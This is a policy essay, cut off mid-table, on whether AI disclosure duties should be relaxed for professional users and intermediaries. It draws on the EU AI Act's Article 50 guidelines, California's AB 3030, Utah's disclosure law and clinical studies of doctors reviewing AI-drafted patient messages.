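# Should AI disclosure duties shrink when users are experts or intermediaries?

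## What can be disclosed about an AI, and who counts as an expert or an intermediary?

AI disclosure duties require companies, public bodies or professionals to tell people what part an AI system plays in what they see, hear or decide. The European Union began to apply a general set of these duties in August 2026. In the simplest case, a shopper types a complaint into a chat window and wants to know whether a person or a program is answering. The matter is harder when professionals are involved. A doctor who opens a diagnostic program knows that it is a program, and her patient, who never uses it, may be content to leave the program to her. People therefore disagree about whether the duties should shrink when the recipient is an expert, or when an expert stands between the AI system and everyone else.

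A hospital doctor choosing a blood thinner for a man with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys might ask an AI assistant that answers from the medical literature. About 650,000 American physicians, roughly two-thirds of the profession, use one such assistant, OpenEvidence, according to company figures that Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) relays from NBC News. To sign up, users need the number that the federal government issues to licensed providers. Drug and medical-device companies pay for the service by advertising on it.

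At noon the doctor gets a call from software with a friendly voice, asking for the notes an insurer wants before it will approve a scan. Firms sell software for this job. Case Health's *The provider outreach call that gets answered and gets the answer* describes an agent for insurers that calls the doctor's office as soon as a file lacks a document and holds a "natural, empathetic conversation" to get it. Before going home, the doctor signs a letter that explains a test result to another patient. An AI drafted the letter from his record, and she changed one sentence before approving it.

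### Four kinds of disclosure

The phone call raises the question of identity notice, which means telling people that they are interacting with an AI. The doctor did not place the call, has no screen in front of her, and hears a caller that speaks like a human, so a notice would tell her something she does not know. The same notice on the morning's assistant would be redundant because she already knows it is an AI.

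An origin label tells a person that an AI made a text, image or recording. It suits cases like the letter signed by the doctor, where the patient is not conversing with a system that could be identified to him. Because the label travels with the page, it can also reach people who never used the system, such as the daughter who reads the letter to him. But the label is crude, since "an AI helped write this" could mean that the AI corrected the spelling or that it made a medical judgment. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* proposes matching the depth of the explanation to the AI's influence on the care. It treats that influence as material when the output serves as a reason for choosing or excluding an option, or for setting the urgency or the follow-up. By that test, an AI can materially influence care even through a letter that looks clerical.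 For example, if the draft told the patient to come back in six months, and the doctor kept that interval because it was already on the page, the AI helped set his follow-up.

Limits disclosure means telling a user what an AI system is for, how well it performs and how it fails. A doctor could use this information to learn whether an assistant handles patients with failing kidneys as well as it handles others, and how recent its literature is. She has little need for an explanation of neural networks. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most physicians cannot explain exactly how a CT scanner works and rely on it because it is reliable. The paper considers reliability in a given setting a better measure of an AI than whether anyone can explain it. Real products often disclose less about their limits.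 OpenEvidence advertises "accurate, complete, up-to-date, precise, and fully unbiased" information, while the footer of its advertising page describes the product as "an experimental technology demonstrator" that gives no medical advice. A doctor who reads both learns nothing about which questions the product tends to answer incorrectly.

Interest disclosure means telling a user who pays for or steers an AI system and what they have set it to promote. On the same page, OpenEvidence states that advertisers can never influence its answers, that its advertising system is separate from the system that produces the answers, and that it marks advertisements clearly. This disclosure is fairly full, though the doctor cannot test it. Advertising is only the most visible interest. A hospital might configure an assistant to prefer cheaper drugs, or an insurer might set up its caller to collect whatever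 helps it refuse a claim. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, should disclose whom they act for as well as that they are AI.

Any of these disclosures can be complete while the others are missing. A caller that opens with "I am an AI assistant" has fully disclosed that it is an AI, but the doctor still cannot tell whether it mishears drug names or why the insurer wants the notes.

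### Three positions a professional can occupy

An expert user is a person who uses an AI system within her own trained occupation. A doctor is an expert user when she uses one to practise medicine, but if she asks a chatbot that night about the lease on her flat, she is a member of the public like anyone else. An expert user doesn't need to know anything about AI. Most of what follows about professionals depends on how much expertise in an occupation helps when the doubt is about the AI system itself.

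On the phone, she is an expert dealing with a system that someone else chose, configured and used to call her for their own purposes. She had no training on it, no manual and no way to decline it in advance. Her expertise helps her discuss the scan and the reasons for it, but hardly helps her work out what kind of thing is calling.

With the letter, the doctor becomes an intermediary, a professional who stands between an AI system and the person its output affects. Stein and colleagues use the word "bridge" for the role patients expect a clinician to play, which is to interpret the AI's output, confirm it, and have the final say. The doctor is also an expert user of the drafting tool, but what she should learn about the tool is a separate question from what the patient should learn. A family doctor who receives a specialist's AI-written report is an intermediary for her patient even though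 she hasn't used any AI. If the hospital's software sends letters out overnight, there is no intermediary, even though the doctor's name is printed on them.

Disclosure duties also fall on different parties. EU law distinguishes the provider, which places an AI system on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. For the letter, the provider is the software firm and the deployer is the hospital.

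### What notice is for, and what too much of it costs

One purpose of disclosure is to prevent deception. People tell a sympathetic colleague things they would not tell an insurer's machine, and an insurer that lets a doctor mistake its AI voice for a colleague takes advantage of that. The false belief is itself the harm, even if the machine makes no mistake with the notes.

Another purpose is informed choice, which is mainly the patient's concern. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) summarises an argument by the health law scholar Michelle Mello and colleagues. They start from the fact that doctors seldom mention the software that interprets heart tracings or the reference summaries they look up, though both affect treatment. This raises the question of whether doctors may also leave AI tools unmentioned. Under the US doctrine of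 informed consent, the test is what would matter to a reasonable patient's decision, and many patients say that AI would. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) critically examines that argument, along with others from patients' rights and from autonomy. It also distinguishes whether doctors are obligated to tell patients from whether telling them would be prudent, since a doctor may have good reason to mention the AI even if leaving it out would not be wrong.

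The remaining purpose of disclosure is to prompt checks. The European Commission says one aim of telling people that they are dealing with an AI is to prevent overreliance, including automation bias. This is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or miss what it misses, despite other evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. The doctor makes an error of commission if she prescribes the dose on the screen even though this morning's blood test is a reason not to. She makes an error of omission if she never asks about an old stomach bleed because the assistant did not bring it up. Laziness is only part of the explanation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also mentions people who overlook signs of an error and people who think the system's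 judgment is better than their own.

Checking an AI's answers should produce appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes this from trust, which is an attitude, and from mere agreement. If the assistant is right 95 times in 100 and the doctor accepts every answer, her record will look excellent, but she will have followed all five wrong answers. Rejecting sound advice is under-reliance, so a warning that only makes her suspicious of everything has also failed. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes advice as helpful or unhelpful rather than right or wrong, which suits help with a letter better than advice about a dose. Under either description, she needs to know where the tool is strong and where it is weak,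 a requirement that *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces to older research on automation. Appropriate reliance is therefore tied much more closely to limits disclosure than to identity notice, since "This is an AI" gives her a reason to check without telling her what to check.

One reason to limit notices is that people stop noticing what they see constantly. Web designers call this banner blindness, and the European Commission warns about it in advising that notices should fit their audience. Cookie pop-ups are a familiar example. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the Commission, in a November 2025 proposal to loosen its rules on them, conceded that they had led to "consent fatigue". Professionals are more exposed to this than consumers because they use the same tool all day. A consumer may see a banner once a month, while a professional may see it forty times before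 lunch and stop noticing it.

Disclaimers can also backfire. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes how a reader may take "this may be inaccurate or incomplete" as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Mello and colleagues caution that telling patients about every tool could overwhelm them and erode their trust, according to a digest by the Greenwall Foundation, a bioethics funder. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that a physician with credible reason to think a tool is faulty does not make its use acceptable by getting the patient's consent, though a habit of disclosure can make it feel as though consent is enough.

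These costs are a reason to require less notice in some cases, but they don't settle which ones. One option is to vary notice by risk. Stein and colleagues propose that hospitals give general written notice of low-risk systems, ask for the patient's agreement to medium-risk ones, such as software that records the consultation and writes it up, and hold a full consent discussion only for the riskiest. Another option is to vary notice by audience, so that experts and the clients of experts are told less. The think tank Bruegel warns that companies may read the exceptions in the cookie reform too broadly, and exceptions based on audience carry the same risk. A firm that saves money or avoids awkwardness by calling its customers "professionals" has an incentive to apply the label too widely.

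### The case for telling professionals less

Three arguments support reducing disclosure duties for some audiences. The most direct is that the expert already knows she is dealing with an AI. EU rules reflect a version of this argument, since they don't require telling people that they are dealing with an AI where this would be obvious to them. The argument seems right for the morning's assistant, because the expert logged in to an AI product to ask an AI a question.

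The argument for dropping the identity notice holds only if the doctor knows that she is dealing with an AI in this exchange, not just that such systems exist. The European Commission notes that people who are aware of chatbots do not necessarily recognise one when they meet it. A doctor who knows all about voice agents may still mistake one for a clerk on the phone, because medical training does not teach her to recognise synthetic speech. Her knowledge also has to stay accurate throughout the conversation. Some services switch between software and staff within one window, so a user who was right about what she was talking to may be wrong ten minutes later. Laypeople also have to stay out of the conversation, and a licence check at sign-up does not prevent someone from later letting a patient type. Even where all these conditions hold, the argument removes only the need for the identity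 notice, since she can know that she is talking to an AI without knowing where it fails or who pays for it.

A more ambitious argument for telling experts less about an AI's limits is that they can judge its output themselves. If a doctor can see that a suggested dose is too high, a warning about doses adds little. But this argument depends on several conditions. The question must fall within her own field, not just within medicine. She needs evidence that doesn't come from the tool, such as a blood test or the patient in front of her, and time to look at it. The errors must also be ones she can notice. She would notice an absurd dose, but she might miss an omitted trial or a well-phrased summary of the wrong guideline. Finally, she must use her judgment, and automation bias is the failure to use judgment one has.

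A doctor who carefully checks every answer from an AI assistant can still miss some facts about it. Suppose two blood thinners suit most of her patients equally well, and the assistant recommends the same one eight times in ten. She will find no fault with any single recommendation, because each is defensible. The tilt appears only across thousands of answers, which only the provider can count. She could also miss that a tool does slightly worse with older patients. Skill at judging single cases does not reveal such patterns, so the argument that experts need less disclosure is weakest for the provider's interests and for error rates.

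The last argument is that the public need not be told about the AI because the intermediary will protect them. US courts accept a similar argument for medicines, where a maker can generally meet its duty to warn by warning the prescriber instead of the patient. But a doctor can protect her patient from a tool's weaknesses only if someone has told her what they are, so it is odd to argue both that she can be told less because she is an expert and that the patient can be told less because she is there to protect them. She must also have the time and authority to overrule the tool, and no stake in keeping quiet about it. Stein and colleagues doubt that a doctor's presence is always enough. They treat a system that is highly prone to automation bias as effectively autonomous, and would require the patient's consent.

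Protection must also be what the patient wanted from the notice. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* quotes two patients who disagree on this. One says of the physician, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." The other would rather know, because the opinion he hears would be partly the AI's. A careful check by the doctor gives the first man everything he asked for, but it does not tell the second whose opinion he is hearing.

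Stein and colleagues take a position between the two. They argue that patients should know AI plays a part in their care, but that a doctor who discounts its advice need not tell them so, just as she need not explain how she weighed a scan against a blood test. They reject the comparison with asking a colleague, which would make it normal not to mention the AI at all. They say that AI tools lack explanations and consistent proof of benefit, that the tools typically prompt an action instead of supplying information, and that hospitals almost always impose them on clinicians who did not ask for them. The last reason applies to an alarm that appears unprompted in the patient's record, but not to the morning's assistant, which the doctor chose to consult.

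## When does the law assume a professional knows they face an AI?

In the European Union, the answer depends on an exception in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50(1) requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. Providers don't have to do this where it is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and the context of use. The duty and the exception have both applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm William Fry, in *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), puts the maximum fine for breaching the duty at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

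The exception does not mention professionals, but the guidelines that the European Commission published on 20 July 2026 explain how it applies to them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means. Companies will probably have to follow the guidelines anyway. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) predicted in *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) that authorities would treat them as binding in practice. The law firm Bird & Bird, in an analysis published by Conventus Law (2026), also expected regulators to follow them closely.

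### What the duty leaves out

Unless an exception applies, providers must tell professionals, like everyone else, that they are interacting with an AI. The Commission lists "professional deployers" among the people an AI system may interact with, so a chatbot's provider must notify a lawyer who uses it at work.

The duty in Article 50(1) covers only direct, two-way exchanges, so it does not apply to much professional software. The Commission excludes search tools that retrieve information without generating any, software that completes a line of text or code, and decision-support systems whose output the user sees but cannot respond to. A warning that pops up in a patient's record probably belongs in this last group, so Article 50(1) would not require that the doctor be told an AI produced it, regardless of her expertise.

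A patient who receives an AI-drafted letter approved by his doctor is also outside Article 50(1), because he is dealing with the doctor. But according to the Commission, the mere possibility that a human could step in or review the output does not remove the duty. Where a service mixes AI and human replies, people must be told which ones come from the AI, unless a human who is the main participant in the conversation has properly reviewed and sent them. If a hospital's website answers patients' questions automatically, the patients should get a notice even if a doctor could in theory intervene.

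### How the test works

A provider relying on the obviousness exception must assess whether it applies and be able to demonstrate that it does. The assessment starts with the audience, which includes the people the system is meant for and anyone else reasonably likely to use it. If a firm sells hospital pharmacists a dosing chatbot for a drug but also leaves it open on its website, patients who have just been prescribed the drug will find it. Those patients are then part of the audience, even if the page is headed "for professionals".

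The provider then works out how well-informed, observant and careful an average member of that audience is. The Commission borrows this standard from the "average consumer" in EU consumer protection law. The expected level is lower if the audience is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities. The Commission says that restricting access to professionals or specialists "could" raise it. Providers should also consider how much the audience knows about AI, which is separate from professional skill.

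Last, the provider asks whether it would be obvious to this average person that she is interacting directly with an AI. The Commission limits the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left", because the exception takes a protection away from people and AI systems are becoming harder to tell from humans. A human-sounding voice, a profile picture of a person, highly personalised replies and a mixed audience all make the exception harder to use. The Commission rules it out where vulnerable members of the public may use the system and would find it less obvious that it is an AI.

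The test depends on what the average user would know, not what the actual user knows. A doctor who has barely heard of chatbots gets no notice inside a closed medical tool because her average colleague doesn't need one, while a machine-learning researcher gets a notice on a shopping site because the average shopper might need it. This is crude, but otherwise providers would have to find out what each user knows before deciding what to tell them.

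### Which tools are exempt

The Commission gives three workplace examples in which the provider does not have to tell users they are dealing with an AI. The first is a coding assistant or code-review chatbot available only to professional developers. The second is an internal assistant for properly trained staff who understand AI and know they are using it, for instance to ask about human resources, legal matters, purchasing or IT problems. The third is an interactive system meant only for properly trained health professionals, which supports diagnosis and suggests treatments.

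Two further examples, unrelated to work, are AI that only helps to run the home appliance it is built into and computer-controlled characters in a single-player video game. The Commission also names three kinds of system that do need a notice: robotic pets that closely resemble real animals, realistic avatars or voices in virtual environments, and helpdesk chatbots whose replies users may mistake for a human's.

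These examples suggest that the setting matters more than the user's expertise. The player of a single-player game needs no expertise to know she faces an AI, because no other person is in the game, and the Commission considers this obvious even to vulnerable players. For coding assistants, the Commission says that the developers' expertise and the context of use together leave no reasonable expectation of a human. But a hobbyist who opens a program to have an AI write code doesn't expect a human either, so the expertise seems to add only some assurance about who the users are.

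The internal assistant supports the same reading. An employee who asks her company's AI legal assistant whether she may accept a supplier's gift is usually not a lawyer. She gets no notice because her employer has trained her to use the assistant and she knows it is an AI. A lawyer in her position would need the same training.

The wording of the health example is more ambiguous. The Commission describes coding assistants as "available only" to professional developers, which implies some control on access, but diagnostic systems as "intended only" for trained health professionals, which could mean no more than a statement in the manual. A diagnostic app that anyone can download would still seem to fail the test, because patients are reasonably likely to use it. The guidelines also don't make clear whether "properly trained" means trained in medicine or trained on the system. A licence check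 at sign-up, like OpenEvidence's, establishes that the user is a clinician but not that she has been trained to use the tool. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) accordingly tells companies only that the coding and internal assistants "may qualify" as obvious, although the Commission lists both as cases where the duty does not apply.

Most providers gain little from the exception. The Commission thinks that one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, so a provider that relies on the exception avoids only that notice and has to prove who its audience is. Many may decide to show the notice instead. The exception is more useful in fields such as health advice, legal assistance, insurance and financial advice, where the Commission considers periodic reminders likely to be necessary because people are at greater risk of being misled.

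Under EU consumer law, a business may have to tell a consumer before the sale that a service runs on AI, even if the AI would be obvious in use. These rules cover only consumers' dealings with businesses, so they don't protect a doctor who uses a tool that her hospital bought.

### What the Commission changed between May and July

The list of professional examples seems to have grown during the consultation. The law firm Covington's (2026) summary of the 8 May draft guidelines lists two examples of obvious interactions: coding assistants for professional developers, and game characters. It does not mention internal assistants or diagnostic systems, so the Commission probably added both in the final version.

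Industry had lobbied for changes of this kind. BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, asked for exemptions in some business-to-business and professional settings. DIHK wanted periodic reminders reserved for high-risk cases because it thought that in standard professional software they would disrupt work and teach people to ignore notices. The May draft had warned that a single notice at the start might be inadequate in long or evolving interactions. The final version treats a single notice as likely to be enough, except in the riskier contexts it lists.

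The Commission also made the rules stricter for AI agents. In the draft, the European Commission (2026) asked that, if a provider could not tell in advance whether an agent would meet a person, it instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it was likely to do so. The final guidelines require providers to build this into the agent's design as well as its instructions, and add a duty to disclose whom the agent acts for. The Commission also made clear that an agent must identify itself to a human who represents or acts for a legal entity, which rules out the argument that an agent's message to a company's purchasing department is only business between two organisations.

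In May the Commission encouraged providers to make sure their systems disclose that they are AI when someone asks. By July this had become a requirement, which also applies when the conversation suggests that the person is likely to be confused about this.

So the Commission relaxed the duty for professionals who open an AI tool and tightened it for people whom an AI contacts, including professionals. The stricter rule may be more open to legal challenge. Article 50(1) covers only informing people that they are interacting with an AI system, and Bird & Bird noted that the AI Act never uses the word "agent". A provider could argue that the duty to reveal whom an agent acts for has no basis in the Act. DIHK made a broader version of this objection when it asked the Commission to state that the guidelines do not extend the law.

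### One doctor, three systems

Suppose the hospital doctor from the previous section practises in the EU. In the morning she opens a diagnostic system that her hospital bought for its clinicians. Only clinicians have accounts, and the hospital has trained them to use it. She describes a patient's symptoms, and the system suggests possible diagnoses and a treatment. This is very close to the Commission's example, so the provider owes her no identity notice.

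Later the program that holds her patients' records freezes, and she opens the support chat on the software company's website. The reply says, "Hi, I'm Sam, I'll look into that for you." The company's customers are all hospitals and clinics, so the chat's audience is professional, as in the morning. But people expect to find humans in a support chat, and Sam could be one. The case matches the Commission's helpdesk example, so she should get a notice. Calling Sam an "assistant" would not be enough, and neither would a banner on the site saying that its services use AI.

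If the hospital ran its own IT assistant for trained staff who knew it was an AI, the provider could rely on the exception, even if the doctor asked it the same question. The provider could not do so if the hospital sometimes had human technicians answer in the same window.

Then the insurer's voice agent calls to ask for a patient's notes. The software firm that provides the agent must design it to identify itself as an AI by the start of the conversation. For phone calls, the Commission recommends an explicit spoken statement, which a distinctive tone can support but not replace. The agent must also disclose that it is calling for the insurer, but it need not disclose the goal the insurer has set for it.

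Her qualifications were the same in all three cases, and only the way she met each system differed.

The same pattern holds for other occupations. A developer who works with a coding agent inside a closed professional tool doesn't need to be told that it is an AI. But if the agent writes to the maintainer of a software library to report a bug, the maintainer needs to be told, however much she knows about coding agents. An engineer who gets an email from a supplier's agent about a delivery date also needs to be told. The Commission suggests putting an AI label at the top of such an email.

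One requirement for agents may apply even to the expert instructing them. The Commission says that an agent should disclose itself to that person at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back. Key steps include cases where it has relied on the output of other AI systems rather than on information directly from a human. A developer may know that her agent is an AI without knowing that the "supplier's confirmation" in its report came from another AI. The guidelines don't explain how this requirement fits with the exception for closed professional tools. A sensible reading would keep this part of the duty, because the exception rests on what is obvious to the user, and the source of a piece of information usually isn't.

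### Relief from marking AI output

Under Article 50(2), providers must put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and make sure that people have a way to detect it. Readers normally see nothing unless they run the content through a detection tool, so the mark is more a technical basis for an origin label than a label itself. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. Deployers have a separate duty to visibly label AI-written text about matters of public interest, with its own exemption for text that a human has reviewed.

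Programmers get the broadest relief. Under point 68 of the guidelines, source code needs no mark, and this can extend to comments in ordinary language that are an integral part of the code. Bird & Bird, commenting on the May draft, thought that a separate README file, which explains to users what a program does, would still need a mark, as would explanations that the coding tool writes outside the code. The final wording is consistent with that reading but does not settle it.

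This exemption does not depend on who reads the code, so a school student's AI-written script is exempt on the same terms as a bank's payment software. The Commission reasons that marking exists to protect people from deception, so it should not cover content that humans are not meant to interpret, verify or act on. That reasoning fits code that goes straight to a machine, but it fits less well when a colleague has to review the code before release, because she interprets and verifies it and might look more carefully if she knew an AI had written it.

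Point 87 exempts some business-to-business and industrial output, and here the readers' occupation does matter. Three conditions must all hold:

- The output is strictly technical, such as an engineering design, a production workflow or a maintenance instruction.
- Only a limited group of people, defined in advance, is meant to see and process it, and they do so as professionals within the organisations of the provider and the deployer.
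- Nobody intends to share it outside the company or make it usable by outsiders, and safeguards such as access controls guard against foreseeable misuse.

Suppose an AI system predicts a fault in a factory's cooling pump and writes repair instructions for the factory's own engineers. The provider doesn't have to mark the instructions. But if the factory plans to send such instructions to an outside repair contractor, the provider has to mark them, even though the contractor's engineers may know more about pumps than anyone at the factory.

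DIHK complained that this makes the exception nearly useless, since companies routinely pass technical documents to customers, suppliers and contractors. It also argued that marking protects nobody in closed industrial processes, which don't involve consumers. The complaint is somewhat convincing for repair instructions, which nobody is likely to use to deceive the public. The argument for the restriction on outside sharing is that a company can't control who reads a document after sharing it, and a mark is useful precisely when a file turns up somewhere unexpected. The Commission kept the restriction in the final version.

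DIHK warned that watermarks could alter the pixel values in AI-synthesised images that doctors use to plan radiotherapy, and so affect patients' safety. The final guidelines exempt the technical processing and reconstruction of medical images within medical devices, including the boxes, contours and heatmaps that software draws on a scan. It is less clear whether the exemption covers images that an AI has synthesised from scratch.

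The Commission distinguishes between AI that records a doctor's consultation and AI that rewrites it, so a transcript needs no mark but an AI-generated summary does, unless another exemption applies. The business-to-business exemption probably does not apply, because a summary of a patient's symptoms is hardly "strictly technical" and may well be sent to another hospital or to the patient.

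## Does the notice lapse when a professional checks the AI's work first?

A California law, AB 3030, requires hospitals and clinics to tell patients when generative AI produced a message about their health, unless a licensed health professional has read and reviewed it. The EU has a similar exemption for some published text. Lawmakers in both places assume that a professional's check makes an AI label unnecessary. The evidence for this is weak. In one simulation, doctors who checked AI drafts missed about two-thirds of the serious errors in them.

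### What California exempts

California's AB 3030 covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. It doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed it as existing law in August 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* (2024).

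Under California's AB 3030, a letter or email must open with a disclaimer that generative AI produced it. A chat must show the disclaimer throughout, and a phone call must include it at the start and the end. Patients must also get clear instructions for reaching a human. A facility that breaks these rules may face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to *California AB 3030*, Wrigley's summary from the Future of Privacy Forum.

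The law no longer requires the disclaimer or the instructions once a "human licensed or certified health care provider" has read and reviewed the message. It does not define "reviewed" or require the reviewer to know the patient, open his record or note what she checked, and a nurse's review counts as much as a doctor's. A California hospital doesn't have to label an AI's letter to a patient if the hospital doctor has read and approved it, even if she changed nothing.

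Legislators added this exemption while the bill was moving through the legislature. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024) lists it among the recent amendments, but also describes a rule that reviewed messages must carry a label telling the patient that AI generated the message and a human reviewed it. That rule contradicts the exemption, so it is probably left over from an earlier version of the bill. If so, California first planned to tell patients about both the AI and the review, then dropped both disclosures for reviewed messages.

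The bill's author, Assemblymember Calderon, argued that patients "struggle to understand who they are communicating with". The exemption fits that concern reasonably well, since a patient who gets a reviewed message is communicating with the person who reviewed it. It fits less well with the Federation of State Medical Boards' April 2024 recommendation that doctors be transparent about their use of AI in healthcare.

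### What the EU counts as review

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to label AI-written text that they publish on matters of public interest, such as an article about a town council's decision or a storm warning. They are exempt if a person or organisation takes legal responsibility for publishing the text and humans have either reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it.

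Under the European Commission's guidelines, a reviewer with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spelling corrections, quick approvals, automated checks and editorial policies that nobody applies are not enough. Whoever holds editorial responsibility should also publish their identity and contact details where readers can easily find them.

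The exemption ends if AI changes the substance after the sign-off. Suppose a doctor at a public health agency checks an AI-written page about measles vaccination, and a colleague then has an AI rewrite it for social media. The agency has to label the new version unless someone reviews it too.

Article 50(4) does not cover the hospital doctor's letter to a patient, because a letter to one person is not published. The Commission excludes private professional correspondence, along with advice that a consultant writes for a client with AI. So if an EU hospital lets an AI send patients one-way letters that nobody reads first, Article 50(4) does not require a label, though California would. The hospital may still have duties under other EU rules, for instance if a high-risk AI system helps to make decisions about the patient.

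The Commission also waives the identity notice for chat replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent, but it doesn't define "properly" for these replies. Its standard for published text would be a sensible guide, and under that standard a clinician who skims a reply and presses send has not reviewed it.

### Professionals who must tell their clients

Utah requires more disclosure from licensed professionals than from businesses in general. Under the Utah Code's *Required disclosures* (2025), a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must disclose this only if the consumer clearly asks. A person in a regulated occupation must disclose it without being asked, aloud at the start of a conversation or in writing before a written exchange. The National Law Review explains that regulated occupations are those that require a state licence or certificate, such as nursing, medicine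 and pharmacy. Utah's duty falls on the professional, whereas Article 50(1) puts it on the software's provider.

Utah first applied this duty to every exchange between generative AI and a regulated professional's client. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a 2025 amendment limited it to high-risk interactions, which involve professionals collecting sensitive information. A nurse who has a chatbot question patients about their symptoms before an appointment would probably have to tell them they are dealing with AI.

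The doctor's letter would probably need no label in Utah either. Professionals there must disclose generative AI when a client is "interacting with" it, and a patient reading a letter is not. insideARM's *Utah Enacts Law Requiring Generative Artificial Intelligence Disclosures* also quotes a definition of generative AI that covers only systems working "with limited or no human oversight". A draft that a doctor checks before sending seems to fall outside that definition, so Utah may have an implicit exemption for reviewed work.

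### How many errors reviewers miss

All these rules depend on the reviewer. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, calls the clinician who checks AI output the "final filter". *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a study of AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, points out that this approach assumes reviewers will catch every critical error, and that automation bias may stop them.

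Biro and colleagues tested the assumption in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, they asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI drafts replying to patients' messages. Four drafts contained serious errors:

- One had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
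- One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error in each faulty draft. The average doctor missed 66.6% of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. A hospital therefore can't use a doctor's edits to prove that she reviewed a message properly.

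After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If that is right, reviewers could catch a smaller share of errors as AI drafts improve. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammogram experiment in which wrong AI suggestions also misled experienced radiologists.

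The study is small, and the doctors were not answering their own patients. All of them worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have missed the blood clot if they had written the reply themselves.

Two of the four errors were omissions, which are especially hard to catch. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) explains that a busy clinician has to answer the message and also think of everything else that might matter. The paper describes an AI checker that looks for errors in drafts. It agreed with doctors' judgments much more often when it could use local context. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a checker could support a human reviewer of published text but not replace one.

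A doctor can also fix every visible error and still send the AI's opinion instead of her own. Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model*, had six cancer doctors answer questions from invented patients, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The unaided replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The content of the edited replies was much closer to the drafts than to the unaided replies. The drafts were less likely than the unaided replies to tell patients to come in and more likely to explain how to manage at home. The doctors also agreed with one another far more when they worked from drafts, which suggests that they were adopting the AI's assessment. Current models are much better than the 2023 model used in the study, which gives doctors even more reason to accept the AI's assessment.

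### What happens in real clinics

Doctors in live practice seem choosier than those in the simulation. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians in pilot projects used no more than 20% of drafts on average. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found almost the same rate, 19.4%, in the logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system. This is partly reassuring, because a doctor who ignores a bad draft and writes her own reply avoids its error.

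In one of the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. That percentage seems to include the many drafts that nobody used. Clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, so about one in seven of those they used went out more or less as the AI wrote it. The pilots measured how often clinicians used and edited drafts, so they can't show how many errors got through.

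The drafts have improved. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the records company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5, while two systems managed by the hospital scored 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also thought the better drafts would need less editing. Cao and colleagues did not establish that the drafts were clinically safe, and they still want a human to review every reply. Nobody seems to have repeated Biro and colleagues' test with drafts of this quality.

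Careful checking takes time, which the drafts are supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study in which AI drafts added errors and unnecessary detail, so doctors might spend longer editing them than writing their own replies. Hu and colleagues found no significant change in reply times in the early pilots, although clinicians felt less burdened. The more checking a law requires, the less time the drafts save, so a hospital that adopted them to save time will be tempted to accept quick reviews.

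### A worked example

Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 messages based on AI drafts. We can use 7.1% as the error rate, because doctors in Chen and colleagues' study saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings of unedited drafts. We can use 66.6% as the miss rate, from Biro and colleagues' simulation. Combining them is only illustrative, because the studies involved different doctors, patients and kinds of error.

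Assume also, as a guess, that a label leads patients to catch one in ten of the errors they would otherwise miss, for instance by phoning to ask.

| How the hospital sends the messages | Dangerous errors that reach patients | Errors left if labels help patients catch one in ten |
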